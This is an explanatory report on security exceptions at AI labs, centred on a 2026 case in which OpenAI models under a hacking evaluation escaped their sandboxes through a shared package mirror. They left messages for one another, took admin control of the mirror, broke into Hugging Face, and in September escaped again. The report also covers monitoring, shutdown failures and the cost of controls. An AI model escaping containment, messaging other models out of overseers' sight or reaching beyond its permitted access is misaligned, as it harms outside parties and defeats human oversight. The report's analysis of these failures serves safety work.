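Exceptions at labs probably outlast their expiry dates for equally mundane reasons. The owner may have moved to another project, and the reviewer may not know whether anything still uses the connection. A two-week trial may have become part of the team's normal work. Or the permanent fix may depend on a platform team with more urgent work. Renewing is also easier, because a refusal may stop an experiment that afternoon.

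AI agents could make this worse. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) considers agents asked to grant access or create exceptions during an emergency. It warns that urgency, ambiguity and social pressure can make such exceptions normal even though they are hard to reverse. An AI developer cannot know who in a customer's organisation may approve an exception, or whether it should expire automatically, so the customer must set those rules. The paper's cases are hypothetical, but the concern seems reasonable because an agent could approve requests much faster than people could review them.

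### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab grants 20 exceptions at the start of each month, and each lasts three months. When one expires, a reviewer either closes it or renews it for another three months. After two years the lab has granted 480 exceptions, not counting renewals.

If the reviewer never renews any, only the last three months' grants are open, which makes 60. If the reviewer renews a share *r* each time, the grants from the three months before that contribute 60 × *r*, those from the previous three months 60 × *r*², and so on. Over eight quarters the number open is

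60 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*⁷).

| Share renewed at each expiry | Open after two years | More than a year old | Renewal decisions due that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 7 | 40 |
| 80% | 250 | 73 | 83 |
| 90% | 342 | 135 | 114 |
| 100% | 480 | 240 | 160 |

An 80 percent renewal rate leaves more than four times as many exceptions open as a policy of no renewals, and the total would continue to rise towards 300. The rate doesn't sound reckless, because the reviewer still closes one exception in five.

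The last column may explain why standards fall. At an 80 percent renewal rate, the reviewer has 83 renewals to decide in a month, along with 20 new requests. If a proper review takes two hours, the renewals alone take 166 hours, which is about one person's full-time job. If the lab hasn't assigned someone to this work full time, reviews will be rushed, and a hurried reviewer is more likely to renew. The renewal rate then rises, which adds to the next month's work.

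The lab can reduce the number of open exceptions by granting fewer or by renewing fewer. If it halved new grants to 10 a month and still renewed 80 percent, it would have 125 open after two years. If it kept granting 20 a month but renewed only 50 percent, it would have 120.

All of this assumes that access ends when an exception expires. If expiry is only a date in a spreadsheet, as it effectively was for the CFPB's 14 expired authorisations, the bottom row of the table describes the lab whatever its reviewers decide.

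### When an exception is the right decision

A lab shouldn't aim for zero exceptions, because a uniform rule imposes the same burden on work with very different risks. Kirlappos and colleagues criticise policies that ignore an employee's role, the sensitivity of the information and the threats in a particular place.

Suppose a lab requires a two-week review before any run gets outbound access, and the delay costs a team $50,000. One team is training a model whose weights are already public, on machines that hold nothing else, so open access would add perhaps $10,000 to the lab's expected losses. Another team is working on an unreleased model, and the same access would add $5 million. The review is well worth the delay for the second team, but it costs the first team five times what it saves the lab, so an exception for the first team is justified. Refusing the exception would also use up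 some of that team's compliance budget on a rule that protects very little.

It is hard to tell which teams should get an exception, because the people who ask for one usually know the work best but also want the answer to be yes. The CFPB's managers defended their position by saying that many of the systems in question were "very low risk" and held none of the agency's data. The Federal Reserve OIG accepted that some posed little risk, but replied that the agency itself had listed a majority as moderate risk and that others held sensitive information. A documented analysis of each system would have made this disagreement much easier to settle, which is a reason to keep good records of any exceptions that are allowed.

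Exceptions can also be riskier in combination. Outbound access may be harmless on an isolated machine until a different reviewer lets that machine read the cluster's main storage. The two reviewers could each make a sensible decision about one request and together open a path from the model weights to the internet.

When many teams need the same exception, the lab should probably change the rule. If half of a lab's exceptions are for one package collection, for instance, a mirror of that collection would remove the need for those exceptions. Kirlappos and colleagues make a similar point about shadow security, which they think companies should study for clues to workable rules.

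### Google's BeyondCorp migration

Google replaced a permissive default across the whole company. Staff computers on its old internal network could connect directly to its servers. Under its new security model, BeyondCorp, connections have to pass through gateways that check both the user and the device. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google moved its staff to the new network while they continued to work.

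To find out which software the new rules would break, Google engineers first sampled the traffic passing through the company's routers and looked for uses the rules would forbid. They also found some unauthorised traffic. They then ran a simulator on staff computers. It let every connection through but logged those the new rules would have blocked. Each log entry identified a user and a service, so the engineers knew whom to contact and what to fix.

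Google automatically moved a computer to the new network if its traffic already complied. After Google put its browser-based applications behind a gateway, it moved more than half of its devices this way within a year.

The remaining cases took longer. Some design software depended on shared network drives, and other programs contacted licence servers in ways the gateway couldn't handle. Google built special encrypted connections for many of these. For a few essential services, it temporarily opened direct access from the new network, but only where there was a concrete plan for a compliant replacement. This condition is stronger than an expiry date because it commits someone to removing the reason for the exception.

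Google could not have finished the job this way because new computers still started on the old network, where people could adopt more software that broke the rules. After fixing the most common problems, Google reversed the default, one site at a time, so that every device went to the new network unless its user's job required an application that engineers had not yet fixed. Users with urgent work could delay their move through a website.

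The disruption seems to have been modest. Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp's share of all technical support issues fell from 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent, and that it caused 30 percent fewer support issues than comparable changes at Google. However, they worked at Google, and support requests don't count people who solved problems themselves. They also don't report how many exceptions were still open. The migration took years, even with strong backing from senior management.

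A lab could use a similar method for researchers' own computers and for routine jobs on the cluster. It would be less useful for new experiments, because last month's traffic doesn't reliably predict which connections a new RL run will need. The simulator stage also leaves every connection open while engineers collect data. That risk was tolerable for Google's office software but would be much harder to accept for code a model had just written. For those workloads, a lab would do better to block connections from the start and learn from failed runs which ones are needed.

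## OpenAI's shared package server, May to July 2026

In the best-documented case of loose access at an AI lab, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 got out of their sandboxes through a shared internal package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's research workloads installed software from the mirror, which OpenAI had set up partly for security. The mirror was a normal part of the research environment, and the case apparently involved no exception to security rules.

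Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself, in a technical report and a shorter summary of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but they studied the models' behaviour. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the shutdown on 19 July.

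### The research environment before the incident

OpenAI ran research workloads in containers, one for each run. Containers start quickly and use little extra computing power because they share the operating system of the machine beneath them, so a lab can create thousands for an RL run and then discard them. But a flaw in the shared operating system may let code escape. On 1 July an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, told a conference that micro virtual machines, which give each sandbox its own operating-system core, were clearly better. He said that security had to come before performance, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI required these sandboxes throughout the container system from 20 July, so presumably some workloads had been running without them.

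OpenAI's network rules varied by workload. Runs that needed the web could read pages through a central cache that enforced OpenAI's restrictions. A team training a model to browse needed only a different configuration, whereas a strict default-deny policy would have required an exception. But anyone investigating a suspicious connection would first have had to find out which rules applied to that run.

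The package mirror was OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a server made by the software company JFrog. It meant researchers didn't have to wait for approval, but it fetched any package it didn't already have from public collections, so it had internet access, which the containers lacked. A mirror with a fixed collection would have been safer, but researchers would have had to wait for someone to add any missing package their models needed.

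Many workloads logged in to the server with the same credential, which OpenAI describes as a deliberate design. It probably saved engineers from issuing and renewing a separate login for each short-lived container, and it meant that a run couldn't fail overnight because its own login had expired. But a shared login makes it harder to tell which workload did what, which makes it an odd choice for an environment where OpenAI wanted to be able to trace each model's network activity. The credential also let models in unrelated runs leave files for one another on the server without exploiting any flaw.

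OpenAI also gave its models some tasks they could not complete by permitted means. In one training run on 8 May, a model had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that its network rules blocked. OpenAI had not intended this, and says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every problem is solvable. Checking each task against the network rules would take staff time, and skipping the check lets researchers use a large dataset sooner.

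The July test had a similar problem. It used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that models discussed in messages on the package server. OpenAI found that models were more likely to use forbidden methods when tasks were hard and when they had longer to work. An unsolvable task is therefore a security risk as well as a flaw in the experiment, but the researchers who prepare tasks may not see the security risk.

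### The decisions, from late May to 19 July

The table lists what OpenAI's staff had found at each point and what they, or the people making the decision, apparently did not know.

| Date | What staff had found | What decision-makers did not know | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A model leaving messages on the package server, and internet access that the rules forbade | Not stated | No response reported |
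| 27 June | An ExploitGym run scanning the internal network and using the server for messages | Models had gained administrator control of the server the day before | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator on the server | Models in separate runs were exchanging messages | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The flaw behind the takeover, which staff had blocked | The server had other unknown flaws | Resumed cyber evaluations |
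| 19 July | Unusual activity involving the server's credentials | The models had broken into Hugging Face | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |

OpenAI has not named the team that noticed the problem in late May or said whom it told. Researchers may have found the behaviour less alarming than it sounds, because they see models cheat all the time. This is usually called reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend, and OpenAI calls fighting it "a constant effort". A team used to patching such tricks could easily treat a new one as a training problem and never report it as a security incident. OpenAI later wrote that these behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A mistake of this kind seems the most likely explanation for the lack of a response, but this is a guess.

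The decision on 27 June is harder to defend. A security tool had raised an alert, and the responders had correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, they may have taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working. Stopping would also have delayed the research team. OpenAI gives neither reason. A fuller investigation that day might have uncovered the administrator takeover eight days before responders found it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this alert and the May sighting among the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

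The models' activity then overloaded the package server, which failed late on 4 July. The outage prompted the investigation that found the takeover, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). This time OpenAI acted quickly. It took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the models' credentials and had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. It also removed the shared credential from new workloads, limited the requests models could make and reported the flaw to JFrog.

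OpenAI responded to the broken package server within a day, but forbidden internet access had gone on for nearly six weeks without a known response. The server failure may have been more noticeable because it disrupted people's work. If a lab relies on disruptions to notice problems, an intruder that doesn't interrupt experiments can go unnoticed for a long time.

The restart on 7 July looks more reasonable given what the people in charge knew, which was that one product had a flaw and they had blocked it. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the messages between models, or did not grasp their significance. Had they understood the messages, they might have seen that closing one route would achieve little, because any model that found another route could tell the other models about it. They might also have questioned whether rebuilding the server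 was enough, since OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the messages and the internet access were available. Models reached the internet again within about a day of the restart.

Jake Williams, a practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had identified the package server as a main target but had not improved its monitoring. The leaders didn't know about the messages, but that doesn't fully answer his criticism. By 6 July they knew that models under test had taken over a server through a previously unknown flaw, and they put the same product back within the models' reach.

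Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, models gained access to 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found evidence of its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion had ended. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July and announced strict new controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026).

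Shutting down the main model took longer. On 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all workloads using its family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running, with a small amount of traffic. OpenAI evidently had no complete list of where its research models were in use.

### Who could stop a run

OpenAI wrote that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping on 27 June. That could mean somebody else made the decision, such as the research team running the evaluation, or it could be a loose description of a decision the staff made themselves. OpenAI also hasn't said who approved the restart on 7 July.

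OpenAI's planned reforms suggest that these powers were unclear inside the company too. It intends to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems and approving their return to use. It will also specify more precisely which teams must take part in a response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the summary published with the technical report, OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. OpenAI says it is building on an existing response plan for AI safety incidents, so some rules probably existed before, but it is adding a procedure for misbehaving models.

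The responders may also have lacked a quick way to stop evaluations if they decided to. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, model or task. Without them, a responder probably had to find each relevant run separately or ask the researchers who had launched it. This would help explain the slow start on 19 July, although the responders also needed time to work out what the alert meant.

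OpenAI has since adopted a rule that its safety, security and research teams should pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On-call staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it, as they seem to have needed on 27 June. Without the rule, an on-call engineer would have to interrupt a colleague's experiment on a suspicion and take the blame if it proved wrong. It's unclear whether the rule would have applied on 27 June, because someone would first have had to rate the alert as that severe.

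OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much blame the company should accept. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. Employees may be reluctant to supply the missing details, given the disputed dismissal of two safety researchers who had worked on the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

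### Monitoring and production safeguards

OpenAI already had a tool that could probably have detected the problem. Its models write out some of their reasoning while they work, and automated monitors can check this text for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security. OpenAI says these monitors had historically focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research workloads. According to the summary, they covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use and many of the largest RL runs, but not the evaluations involved in the incident.

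OpenAI has not explained why it monitored coding agents first. They may have seemed more dangerous because they work on the company's real code, often with an employee's permissions. Research models were in sandboxes, and a lab that trusts its sandboxes has less reason to watch what happens inside them. Monitoring also takes computing power that researchers would rather use for experiments. These reasons are plausible, but the choice meant that if a research model's sandbox failed, the monitoring that might have revealed the failure wasn't running.

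OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident using what it had learned about the behaviour involved. An alert would not have guaranteed a response either, since the run continued after the security tool raised one on 27 June. Forlini concluded from OpenAI's account that the monitoring systems had failed to warn the researchers conducting the evaluation. That is true of the July break-in, but some staff already had warnings by then.

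OpenAI had a better reason for disabling the production safeguards, the protections it applies to the models its customers use. ExploitGym is meant to measure the most a model can do, and the safeguards include filters on dangerous hacking requests that would have blocked much of the test. If a model scored badly because of the filters, OpenAI would learn little about what it could do if someone removed them. OpenAI needs to know this to decide which safeguards a model requires before release.

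But this argument only justifies turning off the filters. A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person would not change the score. OpenAI also left out the standing instructions its products give to models, such as staying within the limits of a task. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Those instructions might have lowered the score slightly by making models more cautious. OpenAI could have measured any such trade-off by running a small part of the test with and without the instructions.

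Another production system, called auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before they happen. In early experiments, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record of the incident. During a hacking test, it could let the model attack its assigned target and block everything else, since researchers might reasonably object if it interrupted the test.

### Convenience or unknown flaws?

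In its first explanation, on 21 July, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated" and attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw in the package server. There is good evidence that such flaws existed, since JFrog's release notes for a corrected version list eight credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). OpenAI found some of them during its later review, so the models may not have used all eight. Still, no security team can install a fix for a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

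A larger or differently organised team might have found some of the flaws first. OpenAI already had models that were good at finding flaws, and after the incident it used its models to search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses. Staff could have assigned them to attack the package server before a test exposed it to hostile code. Staffing may also have mattered on 19 July, when the models used a publicly known flaw in Linux. Faster updates might have prevented that part of the intrusion, which affected OpenAI's systems and not Hugging Face's.

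The Stack suggested that OpenAI paid too little attention to the server while Bhardwaj and his colleagues strengthened the sandbox that connected to it. If so, the problem was how OpenAI allocated its effort, and hiring more sandbox engineers would not have solved it.

Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of LangGuard AI, put more weight on convenience. He told The Stack that it was "entirely unnecessary" for the models to reach a server that fetched packages from outside, because people or other agents could have handled each request and placed the package in a read-only location. He said high-security tests normally use a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction.

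Keirstead's solution would slow down ordinary research, where nobody knows in advance what a model will need. It seems less burdensome for ExploitGym, which has a fixed set of 898 tasks, so staff could prepare most of the likely packages once and reuse them. A model might sometimes need an unexpected tool and score a little lower without it. That would have been a minor drawback compared with the benefit of keeping models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability away from a server with internet access.

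The shared credential let the models exchange messages in May and June, and it contributed to the takeover on 26 June. It matters less to this argument than those events might imply, because the models still got out when testing resumed, after OpenAI had removed it from new workloads. OpenAI removed it within a day or so, which does suggest that the company had kept it for convenience and not because research depended on it.

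Several press reports say that OpenAI put speed first. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quoted a New York Times article of 29 September about two employees who had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times had seen messages, so this evidence is stronger than an anonymous recollection. The Times also reported that no extra protections followed, but for that it relied on the workers' word.

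This is the closest the public evidence comes to showing an explicit choice of speed over security, but it doesn't show that the choice caused the July break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a product deadline may have had little to do with that model's tests. The executives' reply could still have contributed to the break-in indirectly, if monitoring that OpenAI introduced for one set of tests would have spread to the others.

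The Financial Times reported in July that testing and security staff were "freaked out" but not surprised by the incident. The report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*, drew on more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the companies were moving too fast "to do things well", which she thought explained both this incident and a similar one at Anthropic. Toner is not neutral, since she resigned from the board after supporting an attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive.

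The models got out through unknown flaws, and the convenient design meant that those flaws gave them a route to the internet. Neither the flaws nor the design explains why OpenAI continued testing after 27 June or resumed on 7 July with the same kind of server. Those decisions probably mattered most, because OpenAI's own staff had already seen a model misuse the server. More security engineers would have helped only if one of them had heard about the May sighting, connected it with the June alert and had the authority to stop the test.

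OpenAI's technical report does not name any research team that asked for an exception. The access it describes came from the shared package server, which was a permissive default, and from network settings that varied by workload. There may have been an exception that the report does not mention, but the access did not require one.

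## What OpenAI's stricter controls cost its research after July 2026

On 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it announced strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while engineers patched the flaws. It added that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees it at board level, on the controls and their impact, so someone at the company was presumably tracking the delays. OpenAI's posts between July and November give only a partial account, but they are still the best public record of an AI lab slowing its research to improve security.

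Some work was still on hold five weeks after the July statement, which had suggested that the disruption would end once the patches were installed. In September, OpenAI stopped its most capable models again.

### What OpenAI stopped and restored

OpenAI first paused inference by its most advanced models in research clusters whenever a run could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. This stopped a lot of training as well as testing, because a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning are inference. Labs can't train a model to program or browse without this kind of inference.

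OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then considered the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, while others had to change first.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | When and how it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools | Limited code execution fairly soon, then one workload at a time |
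| Late July | RL training on the latest models planned for release | After two weeks |
| By 18 August | The largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| By 18 August | Many workloads that did not meet the new security standard | As each one moves to a more secure environment |
| After 20 September | Training and all inference for the most capable models | 1 October, without internet access |

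Before July, a run went ahead with whatever network settings applied to it, but afterwards each workload stayed off until somebody had reviewed it and judged it safe. Individual review can find risks that a general rule would miss, though it also creates a queue. If a lab has 200 paused workloads and can review five each working day, the last team waits eight weeks, even if its own review takes an hour and finds nothing wrong.

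OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. Some of this work produces the evidence OpenAI wanted before restarting larger runs, so delaying it would probably have delayed everything else. Because of this order, research on making models more capable was delayed more.

The two-week pause covered RL training on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. Other research and work on products for customers continued. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them in tests and extend the monitoring. The pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

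OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run because it first wanted smaller runs to show how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It also wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. Even a perfectly sealed cluster would not have provided that evidence, so security only partly explains the delay, which is also due to alignment research.

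A new model, Astra, makes the effect of the controls on research even harder to measure. In early August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it upgraded its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. It then applied its strictest safeguards to every workload involving Astra or models built for cybersecurity, and to all other cyber-related work.

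OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Forlini reported. The framework had already committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical level. But the two-week pause began in late July, before the formal decision about Astra, so that commitment probably doesn't fully explain the pause. The break-in probably brought forward spending that OpenAI would soon have needed anyway.

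OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment but did not say how many, whereas Anthropic has said how many engineers it moved. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how many experiments OpenAI's reassigned staff would otherwise have run. Those experiments may have been the largest loss to its research.

### The new rule for exceptions

According to its August technical report, OpenAI replaced network settings that varied by workload with stricter rules. High-risk or untrusted workloads cannot access the internet, either directly or through another machine. Technical controls enforce the ban and prevent workloads from changing their own network limits. If a specific task needs web pages, these workloads can at most use a service that supplies stored copies.

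Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages, but only case by case and under the same security controls. OpenAI is limiting outbound access in general to a short list of approved destinations, and it monitors those connections for signs of intrusion or unusually large transfers.

This rules out exceptions for high-risk work, so researchers facing deadlines can't request them and tired reviewers can't renew them. That should prevent permissions from slowly accumulating, as they usually do under case-by-case approval. However, some experiments will probably become impossible in their original form, and researchers will have to redesign them around stored pages.

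The rule also gives teams much more reason to dispute the label "high-risk". A team that wants access to live web pages now has to persuade someone that its workload belongs in the less restricted group. OpenAI applies the strictest safeguards to Astra and to all cyber work, so those cases are clear. An ordinary model that is learning to use a browser is harder to classify.

OpenAI has described substitute controls for the less restricted group, but it has not said who approves a case, who is accountable for it afterwards, or when the approval ends. Those details will largely determine whether the service remains an exception or becomes the normal way to run an experiment.

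### Who receives an alert, and how long they have

The new monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. For Astra, it covers all tool use. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning and need much more computing power.

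OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm or pausing the run starts only after that page, so a run could continue for about an hour after the system first flags a concern without anyone breaking the rule.

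Paging the research team makes sense because its members can often explain behaviour that looks alarming to an outsider. They also have the most to lose from a pause, so it matters that the rule requires a conclusive explanation.

The procedure depends on somebody answering a page. In August OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short time.

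### The September escape and the second halt

The first serious test of these arrangements came on 20 September, during an information-search task that an agent was supposed to complete without internet access. The agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, 2026, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*).

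The monitoring had clearly improved. In July, models were on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. The drop to fifteen minutes is reasonable evidence that the computing power OpenAI used for monitoring helped.

The other two safeguards did badly. The network controls let a model out, although OpenAI had designed them in August so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough for an escape. The two and a half hours was five times the 30 minutes allowed for deciding whether an alert is false, and a fast alarm is much less useful if the run continues after it.

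Kahn concluded that OpenAI's improvements since July were insufficient. That is hard to dispute for the network controls, where OpenAI itself acknowledged a gap. But in August the company had only "started implementing" its stronger requirements, so the September run may have exposed unfinished work as much as bad design. If so, OpenAI's mistake was a decision about speed, because it let the run start before the work was complete.

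The episode may also have been bigger than OpenAI described. Kahn reported that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about this.

OpenAI's second halt was broader than its first. In July and August it had let some advanced models continue under tighter limits. This time, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had strengthened its systems. According to Kahn, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further test attacks on the system before resuming.

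A third condition may follow. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. These would be modelled on safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework, so they were probably not a formal requirement for the restart a few days later.

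OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, after an eleven-day pause. It announced this on 23 October, along with a ban on internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The ban could make training less realistic. Models that never practise finding information, operating websites and using software in training will be less prepared for the work customers give them. OpenAI therefore built an offline substitute, a large indexed collection of stored web pages that models can search and browse. Like a package mirror, it requires somebody to anticipate what a model will need. Stored pages also go out of date, and a copy of a shop or booking site may not respond as the real one would.

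OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment. The models still found ways out of the strengthened sandboxes. It is better for OpenAI to learn this from a planned test than from another company's security team, but the restart did not depend on a finding that escape was impossible. KSL noted that METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system that month, and METR's findings included gaps in what the monitoring covered.

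By November OpenAI had also addressed the failed shutdown. It now stops a training workload automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If staff use the full 30 minutes to decide whether to give that order, deciding takes about fifty times as long as stopping. The automatic stop therefore matters more, provided it works better than the one in September.

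### Adding up the cost

OpenAI has published one measure of the controls' continuing burden, an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. If a run needs 1,000 hours of processor time for inference, the monitors use about 200 more.

If the lab has spare machines for the monitors, the experiment takes as long as before but costs more. Otherwise, the monitors run on machines that researchers would have used, and research slows. A lab with capacity for 1,200 hours of inference could previously use all of it for research and can now use 1,000 hours, a loss of one-sixth.

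| Measure | Calculation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week RL pause | 14 ÷ 365 | 3.8% of a year |
| September halt | 11 ÷ 365 | 3.0% of a year |
| Both stoppages | 25 ÷ 365 | 6.8% of a year |
| Monitoring, with no spare machines | 1 − (1 ÷ 1.2) | 16.7% of the monitored inference |

Losing one-sixth of the monitored inference for a year is equivalent to losing about 61 days of it. At that rate, the loss from monitoring overtakes the loss from the two-week pause after 12 weeks. Because monitoring is permanent, it could easily set research back more than the pauses, which drew most of the attention.

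These figures need several corrections, not all in the same direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* makes clear that the 20 percent applies only to work that OpenAI monitors. An RL run also spends computing power on updating the model's weights, so if inference makes up 70 percent of a run, monitoring adds 14 percent to the whole. Work without tools may need no monitoring. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially by workload.

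The 3.8 percent is two weeks as a share of the year. It would equal the loss only if researchers on the affected projects achieved nothing during the pause and resumed at full speed the day after it ended. The actual loss may be smaller, because they could analyse old results, write code or run smaller experiments in the meantime. It may also be larger, because a run that stops halfway has to restart, which delays the experiments that were waiting for its results.

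Adding the two stoppages together gives an even rougher estimate, because they covered different work and the second included all inference for the most capable models. But a team stopped by both lost 25 days in the roughly ten weeks between late July and 1 October. Losing about a third of that period probably felt much worse than losing 6.8 percent of a year.

The table omits the largest planned run because OpenAI has not said how long it will last or when it would otherwise have started. It also omits the "significant number" of workloads still on hold in mid-August, some of which may have waited far longer than two weeks. The percentages don't include the revenue OpenAI gave up by releasing Astra more slowly.

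Information on engineers' time is also missing. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, Forlini reported. This outside estimate excludes the investigators' salaries and the cost of rebuilding the research environments. At the pay OpenAI advertises, a few dozen engineers working on security for six months would cost a similar amount, excluding equity.

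False alarms could also interrupt more research as monitoring expands. OpenAI has not published how often its severe alerts are wrong. A lab with 100 monitored runs, each producing one false severe alert a month, would have to pause 20 sound experiments a month if a fifth of those alerts took staff more than 30 minutes to clear. Making the monitors less sensitive would reduce that number, but the lab would then miss more real breaches.

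The hardest drawback to measure is the offline environment's effect on the models. If training on stored pages makes a model slightly worse at using live websites, OpenAI may not discover this for months and may not be able to identify the cause. Comparing two small models, one trained offline and one trained with tightly supervised live access, would help. The new exception rule still appears to allow such an experiment, as long as neither is a frontier model.

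### Agreed pacing or emergency pauses

OpenAI alone decided what to stop, when to stop it and when to restart. Some safety experts want countries to make such decisions together, and after the break-in several of them signed a public letter calling for coordinated pacing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters it was important to start building tools for this "across labs and across countries", according to Forlini.

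The main argument for an agreement is that a lab which pauses alone loses research time while its competitors continue. If OpenAI were three months ahead of a rival, losing 25 days would erase more than a quarter of its lead. A manager who expects this will be tempted to pause late, briefly or for as few workloads as possible. An agreed trigger would spread the delay more evenly among labs and take some of the decision away from the people under most pressure.

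The industry was still far from that in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that the leading companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Each company was still judging its own safeguards, and they reached different conclusions in the same week.

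Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) raised the possibility that a short pause would not be enough. It quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, as saying that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought. A two-week pause is long enough to strengthen a sandbox, but probably not to change behaviors that a model learned over months of training.

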